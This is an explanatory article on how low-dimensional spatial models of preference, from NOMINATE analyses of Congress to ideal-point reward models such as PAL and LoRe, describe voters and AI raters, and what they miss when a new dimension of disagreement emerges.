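# Low-dimensional spatial models of preference as a basis for reward models, and the effect of a new dimension

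## What is a spatial model of preferences, and why base a reward model on one?

A spatial model of preferences represents people and the options they choose between as points in a space, and assumes that each person tends to prefer the nearer option. Political scientists have used such models for decades to describe voters, parties and legislators. Machine-learning researchers now use closely related models to build reward models, the functions that score an AI system's responses during its training. In both fields, these models are appealing because a few numbers are enough to describe each person if a few dimensions capture most of what people disagree about. Problems arise when people disagree about something that none of those dimensions captures.

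### People and options as points

Policy positions can be placed on a line from 0 on the far left to 10 on the far right. A voter who wants policy at 4 has an ideal point of 4. Three parties stand at 2, 5 and 9. The voter is one unit from the party at 5, two from the party at 2 and five from the party at 9, and so ranks them in that order.

Because preference falls with distance in both directions, a graph of how much this voter likes each position rises to one peak at 4 and then declines. Preferences of this shape are called single-peaked. Grofman's *Some notes on voting schemes and the will of the majority* defines a single-peaked curve as one whose slope changes sign at most once, from up to down. A group has single-peaked preferences if one ordering of the options gives every member such a curve. This condition rules out some rankings. There are six ways to rank three parties, but only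 four can occur in the example, because no voter on the line puts the middle party last. Someone who wants either full withdrawal from a war or an all-out effort to win it, and likes half-measures least, does not fit on a line that runs from less war to more.

Now suppose that only the parties at 2 and 9 are running. Everyone to the left of the midpoint, 5.5, votes for the party at 2, and everyone to the right votes for the party at 9. In two dimensions, this cutting point becomes a cutting line, which crosses the segment between the two options at its midpoint and at a right angle. *Multidimensional Unfolding* (De Leeuw, 2005) gives the example of 100 US senators voting on 20 issues. The senators become 100 points and the issues become 20 lines, each separating the senators who voted aye from those who voted nay. Every further vote narrows the region in which a given senator can lie, so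 an analyst can infer positions from votes. Real choices are noisier, so in the usual version of the model, people far from the cutting line choose almost predictably, while people close to it choose almost at random.

Spatial models of preference came from economics. Hotelling (1929), in *Stability in Competition*, placed two merchants on a line of customers and showed that the second merchant gains by setting up shop close to the first. Hotelling called distance "only a figurative term for a great congeries of qualities". The line could also measure the sourness of cider, and he used the same incentive to move close to a rival to explain why the Republican and Democratic platforms were so alike. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black proved the best-known theorem about these models. As Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, state it, if preferences are single-peaked,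 the option that the median voter likes best beats any alternative in a majority vote. They add that the result does not extend to candidates who differ in more than one dimension. According to Aldrich, in *Duncan Black*, Black hoped to generalize the theorem into a theory of politics built on preferences and equilibrium, but never finished. Anthony Downs developed the spatial account of party competition in a 1957 book, *An Economic Theory of Democracy*.

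The psychologist Clyde Coombs worked in the opposite direction, starting with people's rankings and asking what arrangement of points could have produced them. Folding the line at a person's ideal point puts the options in the order that person ranks them, so Coombs called recovering the line "unfolding". Today's methods for estimating ideal points combine the spatial theory of voting with measurement techniques from psychology (Carroll 2023, *Ideal Point Estimation*). The dimensions in these methods are latent, meaning that analysts infer them from choices rather than observing them directly. A dimension is therefore any direction along which people differ that helps predict their choices, even if it doesn't match an issue anyone has named.

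### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A language model that has only learned to continue text is not yet a useful assistant, so developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They show human raters a prompt with two responses, ask which response is better, and train a reward model to predict the raters' answers.

The standard tool for this is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every response a score r and makes the chance of preferring one response to another depend only on the difference between their scores:

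P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the sum, over all recorded comparisons, of log(1 + e^−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))). A comparison's term is large when the rejected response has the higher score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the next stage, in which developers train the language model to maximize its responses' scores minus a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. A parameter β sets the balance, and a larger β pushes the model harder towards high scores.

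This procedure loses information when raters disagree. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer response A to response B. Everyone might find the two nearly equal and choose A six times in ten, or 60 people might always choose A and 40 always choose B. The Bradley–Terry model gives the same scores in both cases, with A ahead by about 0.4. Halpern and colleagues make the same point about an evenly divided population, where one comparison per person cannot distinguish general indifference from a split between strong opposing preferences.

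Training the language model then magnifies the gap. At the theoretical optimum, the odds of producing A instead of B are the original odds multiplied by e to the power of β times the difference in scores. For example, if β = 10 and the language model at first produced A and B equally often and nothing else, it produces A about 98% of the time after training. This is harmless if everyone was indifferent, but if the raters were divided, 40% of them almost never get the answer they want.

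A single score thus treats disagreement as noise around a shared truth. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies three assumptions behind this: each person has a preference about a response, the rating task captures it, and aggregation recovers the true signal when raters disagree. The approach works well enough for many tasks, and Halpern and colleagues note its success where evaluators largely agree. But even carefully managed raters disagree fairly often. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's early InstructGPT models, reports that the labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group that had not taken the same screening test agreed 77.3% of the time. The paper calls these rates quite high, given the complexity of the task. The rates don't distinguish disagreement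 caused by carelessness from disagreement caused by different values. Most methods still assume a single underlying reward, according to *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026).

### Pluralistic alignment

Pluralistic alignment is the aim of making AI systems represent people's differing values instead of one averaged set. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three forms of it. Suppose a user asks whether adult children owe their ageing parents care at home.

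- Under *Overton pluralism*, the model sets out the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable. Someone has to decide which answers count as reasonable, and a poor decision can give fringe views a false balance with well-supported ones.
- Under *steerable pluralism*, the model answers faithfully from a perspective that the user or operator specifies, such as a religious tradition or a school of ethics. Developers must choose which perspectives to allow, and a perspective defined too broadly turns into a stereotype.
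- Under *distributional pluralism*, the model gives each answer as often as some reference population would. This suits simulated surveys. It also requires a choice of population, and a model that mirrors a population will repeat its harmful opinions in proportion.

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports the view that ordinary alignment already fits Overton pluralism to some degree, because long conversational answers tend to include a few perspectives. Researchers pursue steerability largely to adapt models to particular cultures, and they test distributional pluralism against opinion surveys.

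A spatial model most directly supports steerable and distributional pluralism. An AI system can be steered towards a rater's position, and the spread of all positions describes a population. The model is less useful for Overton pluralism, because geometry does not determine which positions are reasonable.

### What a few axes offer, and what they leave out

Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024) base reward models on Coombs's ideal points in their method, *PAL*. They argue against the alternative of training a separate reward model for each person, because it takes a great deal of data from each user and the result does not carry over to anyone else. Few raters will supply that much data. Preference data are sparse in any case, because a small group of people judges a small sample of prompts and responses. The reward model has to generalize from these judgments to new responses, prompts and people.

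A spatial model pools everyone's comparisons to estimate the shared space, so an individual's comparisons only have to locate that individual within it. Chen and colleagues show that, if we read a difference in scores as a difference in distances, the ordinary reward model is a spatial model in which everyone has the same ideal point. Letting the ideal points differ is therefore a modest extension.

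Low-rank reward models similarly build every rater's reward from the same few components, called the reward basis, and describe each rater by a short list of weights on those components. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) cites earlier work in which as few as ten comparisons were enough to estimate a new user's weights. Freedman proposes learning the basis once, which is the more demanding step, and then fitting only new weights as society's values change.

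However, no choice of weights can express a preference that the axes leave out. If a reward basis covers only length and formality, a rater who cares about religious tone still receives a position, but it describes only their taste in length and formality. This error can be hard to detect using the model alone. Freedman tested the method on simulated raters from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, whose values were weights on six moral foundations: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. The fitted models ordered between 86% and 91% of response pairs as the simulated raters would have. But the raters and the fitted models used the same six axes, so the experiment could not have revealed a seventh. Freedman also derives a bound on how far the system can lag behind a changing population, but the bound measures each person by the best approximation available within the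 fixed basis, so it excludes any error from preferences outside that basis.

Spatial reward models also keep two of the three assumptions behind RLHF. They drop the assumption that disagreement is noise, but still assume that each rater has a fairly stable preference and that the rating task captures it. They therefore assign a position even to a rater who answers at random.

### Three ways for a new dimension to emerge

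An axis can reveal differences between people only if both the people and the options vary along it. If two replies have the same coordinate on an axis, each rater is equally far from both along it. The two terms then cancel when the model uses squared distance, as it usually does, and the choice carries no information about the rater's position on that axis. If the replies differ but all raters want the same thing on that axis, it shifts everyone's preference by the same amount, and a single shared score captures the effect. So "a new dimension emerges" can describe three different events.

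People may begin to disagree about something new. For example, raters who all once assumed that a chatbot should keep a polite distance might start to disagree about whether it should act as a friend. Even with the same raters and replies, the old comparisons would no longer reflect the raters' preferences.

Alternatively, new people may join who differ in a new way. A company that has recruited raters in one country might add raters from another, where people disagree about how bluntly an assistant may contradict an elder. The old comparisons remain correct for the old raters but are of little use for predicting the newcomers' preferences. Freedman's mathematical treatment of changing values deliberately doesn't distinguish between existing raters changing and new people joining, since both alter the distribution of preferences in the population. But a change in existing raters calls for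 fresh judgments from them, while the arrival of new people calls for enough judgments from the newcomers.

An old disagreement can also become visible because AI outputs start to vary in a new way, even if nobody's preferences change and nobody new arrives. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the language model almost never produces the religious reply, raters don't get to choose it, and the disagreement doesn't appear in the dataset.

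This happens in practice. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, who chose among responses written to reflect different values, and put the same prompts to 21 language models. The survey used two broad dimensions of values from earlier international research: traditional against secular-rational, and survival (an emphasis on economic and physical security) against self-expression. Within every country, people varied widely on both. The models' English answers fell almost entirely in the secular, self-expressive corner and matched only 41% of people's preference scores. In 60 to 80% of cases, a set of four responses from a model contained no traditional answer, or no survival-oriented one. More comparisons of the same kind would not have helped, but asking one model for four responses "that represent diverse values" raised the share of sets with at least one traditional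 answer from 15% to 60%.

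## How well do one or two dimensions describe voters, parties and legislators?

The best evidence that a few dimensions can describe political preferences comes from the US Congress, where a single dimension accounts for about four in five votes over two centuries. Low-dimensional models describe ordinary voters much less well. Even among legislators, a good fit doesn't necessarily mean that preferences are one-dimensional, because two cohesive parties can make votes look that way when their members disagree about many separate issues.

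### How NOMINATE turns votes into positions

The standard method is NOMINATE, short for Nominal Three-Step Estimation. The political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed it to analyse roll calls, the votes in which a legislature records how each member voted. In *X-Politics*, McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal explain the idea with a road atlas. A table of driving distances between cities contains enough information to redraw the map. For legislators, the distance is a disagreement score, the share of roll calls on which two members took opposite sides. Two senators who disagreed on 200 of the 500 roll calls they both voted on have a score of 0.40. The scores for every pair yield a map in which frequent opponents are far apart. Rotating the map changes none of the distances, so the analyst has to work out what the axes mean.

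This first map contains legislators but no votes. NOMINATE gives every roll call two points of its own, one for the policy that follows if the yeas win and one for the policy that follows if the nays win. The cutting line runs midway between them. A legislator at distance d from an outcome values it at

u = s × e^(−d²/8)

where s is the strength of the spatial signal relative to everything else that affects the vote. The chance of a yea then follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with u(yea) and u(nay) as the two scores. The one change is that an outcome's score now depends on who is judging it. Take a legislator half a unit from the yea outcome and one unit from the nay outcome. If s is 10, the chance of a yea is about 70%, and if s is 30, it is about 93%. The curve for u is bell-shaped, so two distant outcomes look much alike. A senator on the far left may see little to choose between a conservative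 proposal and a very conservative one, while a senator on the far right sees a large difference.

The fitting procedure starts from a map based on how often legislators agree, then repeats three steps. It keeps the legislators' positions fixed and finds the two points for each roll call that make the recorded votes most probable. Then it keeps the roll calls fixed and finds the most probable position for each legislator. Finally, it re-estimates s. It stops when positions barely change between rounds. The procedure does not use party labels. Legislators at the extremes are hard to place exactly, because those far enough to the left all vote the same way on almost everything, so the procedure limits how far out they can be placed.

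### Two centuries of votes on one axis

Poole and Rosenthal (1990), in *Patterns of Congressional Voting*, applied a version of the method to the roll calls of both houses from 1789 to 1985. After dropping nearly unanimous votes, they had 70,234 roll calls and more than ten million individual choices. One dimension accounted for about 80% of the choices, and a second added about three percentage points. In the Senate, a third dimension added only one more point and required 77,479 extra parameters.

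Poole and Rosenthal also fitted models with up to 50 dimensions to three Houses. For the Houses of 1957–58 and 1981–82, dimensions beyond the second improved the fit very little. The House of 1851–52 showed signs of as many as four dimensions, but four accounted for only 78% of its votes. They concluded that either a few dimensions describe voting well or no spatial model does.

Someone who always guessed that a member of the House voted with the majority would be right 66.7% of the time, so the axis's 80% improves on a fairly high starting point. A single axis would also do quite well even if voting were truly two-dimensional, because it helps to predict any vote whose cutting line is not exactly parallel to it. Poole and Rosenthal calculated that if legislators were spread evenly over a disc and always voted for the nearer outcome, one axis would still classify 78.9% of their votes correctly,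 which is uncomfortably close to 80%.

Real legislators do not always vote for the nearer outcome, however. The two-dimensional model itself got 16.5% of votes wrong. Allowing for this, one axis can be right in two ways. It can agree with the two-dimensional model when that model is right, or disagree with it when that model is wrong:

0.835 × 0.789 + 0.165 × 0.211 = 0.694

If two dimensions mattered equally in Congress, with the observed amount of error, one axis would score 69.4%. The actual score was more than ten points higher. In the House, the first axis alone correctly classified 84.3% of votes on average, and the second alone 70.8%, which is only about four points better than guessing the majority side.

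Because lopsided votes are easy to classify, researchers usually report the proportional reduction in error (PRE) as well. This is the share of the errors made by always guessing the majority side that the model eliminates:

PRE = (votes on the minority side − the model's errors) / votes on the minority side

A PRE of 1 means that the model makes no errors, and a PRE of 0 means that it does no better than guessing the majority. McCarty and colleagues give the example of the Senate's final vote on the Open Housing Act of 1968, which passed by 71 to 20. The model misclassified three senators, so it was right 97% of the time. Guessing yea for everyone would have misclassified 20 senators and been right 78% of the time, so the PRE is (20 − 3) / 20 = 0.85.

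Converting accuracy to PRE also makes the fit to the historical record look weaker. When Poole and Rosenthal let members' positions change steadily over their careers, one dimension correctly classified 83.0% of House votes and two classified 85.2%. Against the 66.7% baseline, these figures correspond to PREs of about 0.49 and 0.56, so the first dimension removes about half of the baseline's errors and the second removes a further 7% of the baseline's errors.

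### Parties and the agenda

The 69.4% benchmark assumes that legislators are spread evenly over a disc. But members of Congress cluster by party, and the two clusters have moved apart. By the Congress that convened in 2007, one dimension accounted for about 93% of votes, according to McCarty and colleagues. Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks (2014), in *Polarization and Ideology*, argue that a gap between parties could produce such a result no matter how many things members disagreed about.

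They tested the idea on simulated legislatures, where they could set the true number of dimensions. Each legislature had one party of 51 members and another of 50. Members cared about one to 20 policy dimensions, and within each party, their positions on different dimensions were independent. The researchers set the parties' average positions up to seven standard deviations apart on one to four dimensions. Members then voted, with some random error, on proposals spread evenly through the policy space. No leader pressured members or controlled the agenda. The researchers ran 3,600 simulations and analysed 525 votes from each with NOMINATE.

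In simulations where the parties' averages coincided, one axis fitted as well as it does in the real Senate only if the true number of dimensions was between one and three, so a fit that good did indicate few dimensions. When the averages stood three standard deviations apart, the results usually fell within the range of real postwar Senates whether the members disagreed on one dimension or 15. The fit of a single axis was weaker in some simulations where the parties differed on only one dimension. A gap of three is modest by American standards, since even the Senate of 1959–60, perhaps the least polarised since the Second World War, had a gap of about three or four.

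To see why this happens, suppose that there are 15 dimensions and that the parties are four standard deviations apart on four of them. The parties' averages are then eight standard deviations apart in a straight line. Members' positions have a variance of 17 along that line and 1 in each of the 14 directions at right angles to it. The line between the parties therefore explains far more votes than any other axis, and the remaining disagreements look like noise.

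Analysing each party separately removes the gap. In the simulations, this recovered roughly the right number of dimensions even when the parties were far apart. Aldrich and colleagues then did the same for the Senate from 1945 to 2010. When all senators were analysed together, the benefit of adding a second dimension shrank over time to almost nothing. Within each party they found no such decline, and the number of dimensions may even have risen slightly. This suggests that senators' disagreements stayed about as varied while the parties moved apart. The evidence is not conclusive, because it comes from a visual comparison with the simulations rather than a formal test, and it uses only votes that split a party, which may be unusual.

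Real parties also have powers that the simulated ones lacked. Aldrich and colleagues draw on work by Frances Lee, who argues that senators often vote as members of a team. Any issue on which the two teams take opposite sides then falls on the first axis, even an unideological one such as how to share out local projects. Aldrich and colleagues also cite research by Jeffery Jenkins on the Confederate Congress, which had no strong parties and whose votes showed little low-dimensional structure. Poole and Rosenthal's results fit this account. Their model does worst between 1815 and 1825, after the Federalist party collapsed, and in the early 1850s, when the Whigs were collapsing.

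Party leaders and committees influence which proposals reach a vote. Members cannot reveal a disagreement that no proposal brings out, just as people comparing AI responses cannot reveal a preference about something that never varies between them. To test whether the agenda had an effect, Poole and Rosenthal sorted House votes by topic, first into six categories and then into 13. A second dimension did not help significantly more in Congresses with a more varied mix of topics. For the House of 1977–78, they also estimated members' positions separately from votes on different topics. The distances between members based on social welfare votes correlated at 0.91 with those based on votes about managing the government.

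These tests make it unlikely that Congress looks one-dimensional simply because it votes on few subjects, but they cannot rule out selection within each subject. A chamber may vote on farming, defence and welfare in the same year but consider mainly those proposals on each subject that divide the parties.

### Ordinary voters

Party leaders don't tell voters how to answer surveys, so voters' opinions are a better test of whether views on different issues naturally go together. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that for most people they do not. *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?* (Malka, Lelkes and Soto, 2017) recounts that in American surveys from the 1950s, a right-wing answer on one issue usually did not predict a right-wing answer on another. Converse called this kind of connection between opinions "constraint". Political scientists generally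 think that where constraint exists, people have learned it. Politicians combine unrelated positions to build coalitions, and citizens who follow politics pick up which views belong together.

A weak connection between answers has two possible explanations, though. People may hold firm views in unusual combinations, or they may give answers that they would not repeat a month later. Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan (2018), in *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability*, separated the two with data from a survey that put the same policy questions to Americans in January and February 2014. There were 1,137 respondents in the first round, and 513 of them answered again in the second. The statistical model treats each answer as a sum of three parts:

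answer = (weight of the issue × person's position on the axis) + person's lasting view on that issue + everything that changes between surveys

The first part is ideology, which here means only what a person's other opinions can predict. The second is idiosyncrasy, and the third is instability. The table gives each part's average share of the variation in answers. Figures marked "about" are what remains after subtracting the other two shares.

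| Respondents and model | Ideology | Idiosyncrasy | Instability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone, one axis | 14% | 42% | 45% |
| Everyone, two axes | 24% | about 31% | 45% |
| High political knowledge, one axis | 23% | about 39% | 38% |
| Low political knowledge, one axis | 12% | about 37% | 51% |

One axis thus captures about a quarter of the stable variation, and two axes capture a little under half. Some steady opinions fell largely outside the axes, such as those about marijuana and immigration, which respondents' other opinions barely predicted. Views on Medicare, taxes and social security fitted the axis best. The axis also differed between people who knew little about politics and people who knew a lot. Attitudes to guns and unions were among the best predictors of other views in the first group and among the worst in the second.

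The same method, applied to questions that both groups answered, attributed 55% of the variation among state legislators to ideology, compared with 15% among citizens. Surveys and roll calls may give different results partly because a roll call offers only two options. When the researchers merged the survey's detailed answers into three (move policy left, keep it, move it right), ideology's share among citizens rose from 14% to 20%. People were more consistent about which way policy should move than about how far.

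Freeze and Montgomery (2015), in *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint*, argue that earlier research overstates how unstable and incoherent mass opinion is. Lauderdale and colleagues cannot fully settle the dispute, because with only two rounds of interviews they could not tell a changeable answer from a genuine change of mind. Vivyan, Lauderdale and Hanretty (2025), in *Idiosyncratic Issue Opinion and Political Choice*, analyse British surveys that interviewed the same people repeatedly. They find that idiosyncratic opinions are widespread and significantly affect people's political choices, which makes electoral politics "highly multidimensional and therefore volatile".

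Outside the United States, the meaning of the main axis changes. Malka and colleagues used surveys from 1989 to 2014, covering 325,802 people in 99 nations, to test whether people with right-wing cultural views also hold right-wing economic views. They compared three cultural attitudes (on sexual morality, immigration and women's role in the workforce) with two economic ones (on social welfare and the ownership of business). The average correlation within a nation was slightly negative for all six pairs, between −0.01 and −0.06. Depending on the pair, the correlation was significantly positive in 7% to 21% of nations and significantly negative in 34% to 58%.

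Malka and colleagues interpret the negative correlations as a contrast between protection and freedom. Some people want both traditional norms and a government that protects them from economic risk, while others want neither. This pattern was more common in post-communist countries, in less developed and more traditional ones, and among people who paid little attention to politics.

Correlations this close to zero mean that a person's economic views are almost no help in predicting their cultural views, so one dimension cannot describe both well. One dimension would have described people well if the correlations had been strong, whether positive or negative. The sign would only have determined which economic views went with which cultural views. Unreliable answers shrink correlations, but probably not enough to change this conclusion. If 45% of the variation in every answer came from instability,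 as in the American survey, a measured correlation of −0.06 would correspond to a true one of about −0.11.

These figures are a closer comparison for AI raters than the congressional ones, since most raters are members of the public. They are also a reason to be cautious about pooling data from different countries. If two attitudes are positively correlated in one country and negatively correlated in another, an axis fitted to both populations may not describe either one.

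### Party systems

Parties are more consistent than voters, but one axis does not describe European parties either. The main source is the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, which asks political scientists to place each party's leadership on a series of scales. *The 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey on political party positioning in Europe* (Rovny, Polk and colleagues, 2025) reports the latest results, from 609 experts and 279 parties in 31 countries. A party's position on economic questions is now essentially uncorrelated with its position on European integration. The correlation between positions on integration and immigration, however, rose from 0.31 in 2014 to 0.51 in 2019 and 0.53 in 2024.

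A single left–right score would be misleading for radical-right parties. They agree closely on immigration, but their economic positions have spread out. Vox in Spain and Alternative für Deutschland in Germany are economically right-wing, while the Rassemblement National in France is vaguely centre-left. An economic axis would separate parties that agree closely on the issues they care about most.

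A spatial model of European politics therefore needs at least two axes, one for economics and one for what Rovny and colleagues call the transnational cleavage over immigration and the EU. Even on the second axis, positions on the two issues are only loosely related. Their correlation is 0.53, so positions on immigration account for only 28% of the variation in positions on European integration.

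The number of dimensions also depends on what the survey asks. In 2024 it asked about limits to executive power and the independence of judges for the first time. The experts' placements of parties on these questions correlated strongly with their placements on the EU, at 0.73 in eastern Europe and 0.55 in the west. The new questions therefore mostly fell along an existing dimension, but the earlier surveys could not have shown this.

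### Polarisation and the effective number of dimensions

Counting axes treats two issues as either separate or the same, although most pairs are partly related. Koedam, Binding and Steenbergen (2025), in *Multidimensional Party Polarization in Europe*, instead calculate an effective dimensionality from the correlations between parties' positions. They argue that measures of polarisation, which usually look at one dimension at a time, should account for whether divides reinforce or cross-cut each other. Divides on economics and culture reinforce each other when the same parties oppose each other on both, and cross-cut when opponents on one are often allies on the other. Two party systems can differ in this way even if their gaps on each dimension are equally wide.

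There are several formulas for effective dimensionality. One common version, for two axes with correlation r and equal variance, is

effective dimensions = 2 / (1 + r²)

The result is 2 when the axes are unrelated and 1 when they coincide. For immigration and European integration in the Chapel Hill figures, it falls from 1.82 in 2014 to 1.56 in 2024. For economics and European integration in 2024, it is 2.

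The formula also helps explain the simulations by Aldrich and colleagues. Suppose that two parties stand four standard deviations apart on each of two dimensions, and that positions on the two dimensions are uncorrelated within each party. Across the whole legislature, the correlation is 0.8 and the effective number of dimensions is 1.2, but within either party the effective number is 2. Polarisation reduces the number of dimensions needed to tell members of opposing parties apart, but it doesn't change the disagreements within each party.

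Aligned opinions may cause polarisation as well as result from it. *SimPol* (Freire, Cha and colleagues, 2026) used survey data from 2016 to work out which political beliefs go together in each of 23 European countries. People's left–right self-placement was related to their other beliefs in a fairly consistent direction in western Europe, but not in eastern Europe. The study then simulated 2,000 people for each country, all starting with random opinions. Each person adjusted those opinions to fit the country's typical pattern of beliefs and to agree with their social contacts. When the simulation gave a high weight to consistency with that pattern and a low weight to agreement, the western populations became much more polarised than the eastern ones. When both weights were high, the difference largely disappeared.

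This is evidence about a possible mechanism, since no real population went through the process. Freire and colleagues measure polarisation by how much the distance between two people's opinions varies from pair to pair, and part of the result follows from that choice. The distances vary widely when everyone's opinions line up on one axis, because some pairs agree on everything and others on nothing. They vary less when opinions on different issues are unrelated, because most pairs then agree on some issues and disagree on others. Aligned opinions would therefore raise the measure even if people were no more divided on any single issue.

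### What a good fit supports

The congressional percentages measure fit rather than held-out accuracy, because the model estimates each cutting line from the same roll call that it then classifies. Overfitting is probably a small problem, because the basic two-dimensional model has about 34 recorded choices per parameter. But predicting a new vote is harder than classifying an old one, because the analyst has to know where the new cutting line falls.

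Poole and Rosenthal used senators' positions, estimated from votes in 1985, to predict the Senate's 1987 vote on Robert Bork's nomination to the Supreme Court. Senator Arlen Specter had announced that he would vote against Bork and Senator Charles Grassley that he would vote for him, which put the cutting line between the two. The model predicted that Bork would lose 59 to 41. He lost 58 to 42, and the model was right about 93 of the 100 senators. However, it needed those announcements to place the cutting line. Poole and Rosenthal acknowledge that their work "says nothing about how specific issues get defined in terms of the structure". They could not explain why the Senate rejected Bork but unanimously confirmed Antonin Scalia, who was perhaps equally conservative.

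A high average can also hide a subject that the axes do not capture. In the House of 1977–78, one axis correctly classified about 83% of votes overall but only 75% of those on agriculture, where its PRE was 0.21. A second axis raised the figure for agriculture to 80%, but this added less than 0.2 percentage points to the overall score because only 49 of that House's 1,540 roll calls concerned agriculture. An analyst who looked only at the overall score would have seen no reason to add a dimension, even though farm votes followed a different pattern. Civil rights votes in the 1940s are a more serious case. Checking the PRE for each subject reveals such gaps, but only if the subject comes up for a vote and someone has given it its own category.

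A good fit therefore supports predictions about similar people choosing between similar options, but it does not show how many values those people hold. In simulations by Aldrich and colleagues, a legislature with one source of disagreement and a legislature with 15 could produce almost the same fit. A model fitted to either legislature could predict the next party-line vote, but in the second legislature its predictions would fail when a proposal divided members over something on which the parties did not differ.

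## How are raters' comparisons turned into positions and rewards?

Legislators all vote on the same proposals, so NOMINATE can give every roll call its own points and fit them directly. Raters each judge a small and mostly different set of AI responses, and a reward model must also score responses that nobody has judged. Spatial reward models therefore calculate a response's position from its text. Training must learn the rule for this calculation and the raters' positions at the same time.

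### From text to positions

PAL, the method of Chen and colleagues, starts from an embedding, a list of often several thousand numbers that a pretrained language model computes for a text. A small neural network f converts the embedding of a prompt and response into a point in a space with fewer dimensions. The language model can stay fixed.

To limit how many comparisons each rater must make, PAL builds all ideal points from K prototypes, which the whole population shares. Rater i has K weights, none of them negative, that add up to one:

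a_i = w_i1 × p_1 + … + w_iK × p_K

With prototypes at 0 and 1, a rater with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 has an ideal point of 0.2. PAL passes ideal points through the same network f, so raters and responses end up in the same space. The chance that rater i prefers A to B is then

P = h(‖f(B) − f(a_i)‖² − ‖f(A) − f(a_i)‖²)

where h is an increasing function, usually the logistic one, that equals one half when the distances are equal. Chen and colleagues call the squared distance the "reward", although they note that it is really a cost, since people prefer responses with smaller values. Here, a response's reward is minus its squared distance.

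Suppose a brief response lies at 0, a detailed one lies at 1, and f leaves positions unchanged. For a rater at 0.2, the squared distances to the two responses are 0.04 and 0.64. The difference is 0.6, so the logistic function gives the rater about a 65% chance of choosing the brief response. For a rater at 0.8, the chance is about 35%. If half the raters are at 0.2 and half are at 0.8, the average chance is 50%, and an ordinary Bradley–Terry model gives the two responses equal scores.

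Training begins with random values for the network, the prototypes and the weights. At each step, the algorithm takes a random batch of comparisons, computes the distances, and adjusts all three to make the recorded choices more probable. In an example where only one rater's position is adjusted, the rater starts at 0.5, where the model gives the brief response a 50% chance of being chosen. If the rater chooses it, a step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the rater to 0.4 and raises that chance to 55%. If the rater chooses the brief response in 65 of 100 such comparisons, the position settles near 0.19.

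If the rater chooses it all 100 times, moving the rater's position further left always improves the fit. NOMINATE has the same problem with legislators at the extremes. PAL's weights keep the rater's position from going past the outermost prototype, but this can lead to wrong predictions. If the prototypes are at 0 and 1, the model can place someone whose true ideal point is 1.3 no further out than 1. It then predicts that this person prefers a response at 1 to one at 1.5, when they actually prefer the one at 1.5. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL does not generalize to newcomers outside the region its prototypes enclose. The model has the right axis here, so this failure differs from omitting a dimension, and adding a prototype further out would fix it.

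PAL's second form lets the ideal point depend on the prompt, because the same person may want a short answer to a factual question and a long one to a personal question. Each prototype is a function that turns a prompt into a direction, and a rater's weights mix these directions. The model scores a response by how closely the response's vector lines up with the mixture. The weights stay the same from prompt to prompt, so the model still needs only K numbers to describe each rater. Chen and colleagues recommend this form as the default, because the fixed form can take more engineering effort to reach similar results.

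### Why squared distance leads to a linear model

For a rater at a and responses at x and y on a line, the difference of squared distances is

(y − a)² − (x − a)² = y² − x² − 2a(y − x)

The a² terms cancel, so the result is linear in the ideal point. With responses at 0 and 1 it is 1 − 2a, which gives 0.6 for the rater at 0.2 and −0.6 for the rater at 0.8. The same cancellation works in several dimensions, and it lets us write the reward as

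reward(x) = 2a·x − ‖x‖²

An ideal-point model in d dimensions is therefore a linear model with d + 1 components. Raters put different weights on the response's d coordinates, but they all put the same weight on the last component, −‖x‖². *One for All* (Canal, Mason and colleagues, 2022) used this kind of substitution to learn people's ideal points together with the distance measure they share. If PAL's network f is nonlinear, the difference is linear in the mapped ideal point f(a) but not in the prototype weights.

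Low-rank reward models start from the linear form. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such model, also called LoRe, and shows that PAL's second form is a special case of it.

Linear and ideal-point models allow different preferences. If length is the only component, a linear model can represent people who want longer or shorter responses, but not people who want a medium length. Adding minus the squared length as a second component lets it represent them too, and a neural network can learn such a component from data. A linear model with unrestricted weights can also give that component a negative weight, which describes someone who prefers both extremes to the middle, such as a voter who wants either full withdrawal from a war or an all-out effort. An ideal-point model cannot represent such a person on a single axis, because everyone has the same positive weight on −‖x‖².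 The extra flexibility requires one more weight per person.

### Opposite tastes and the sign of the weights

In the version of LoRe that Bose and colleagues tested, one matrix converts a fixed embedding of 4,096 numbers into the component scores. With ten components, the matrix has 40,960 entries, which all raters share, and each rater has ten weights. A rater's weights cannot be negative and must add up to one, so they can be treated as shares. Training fits the matrix and the weights together by minimizing the logistic loss.

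The ban on negative weights creates a problem when people want opposite things. Suppose formality is the only component, and response A scores 1 and response B scores 0. A rater with weight w chooses A with probability 1 / (1 + e^−w), which is 73% when w is 1 and 50% when w is 0. Only a negative weight brings the probability below 50%, so a model without negative weights cannot represent anyone who prefers B, the less formal response. Under LoRe's stricter rule, a single weight must equal one, so every rater has the same reward.

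Adding a second component that measures informality solves the problem. The two raters then have weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1). But LoRe then needs two components to describe one dimension of disagreement. If K weights must add up to one, only K − 1 of them can vary freely, so raters in a model with K components can differ along at most K − 1 dimensions. The same limit applies to PAL with K prototypes.

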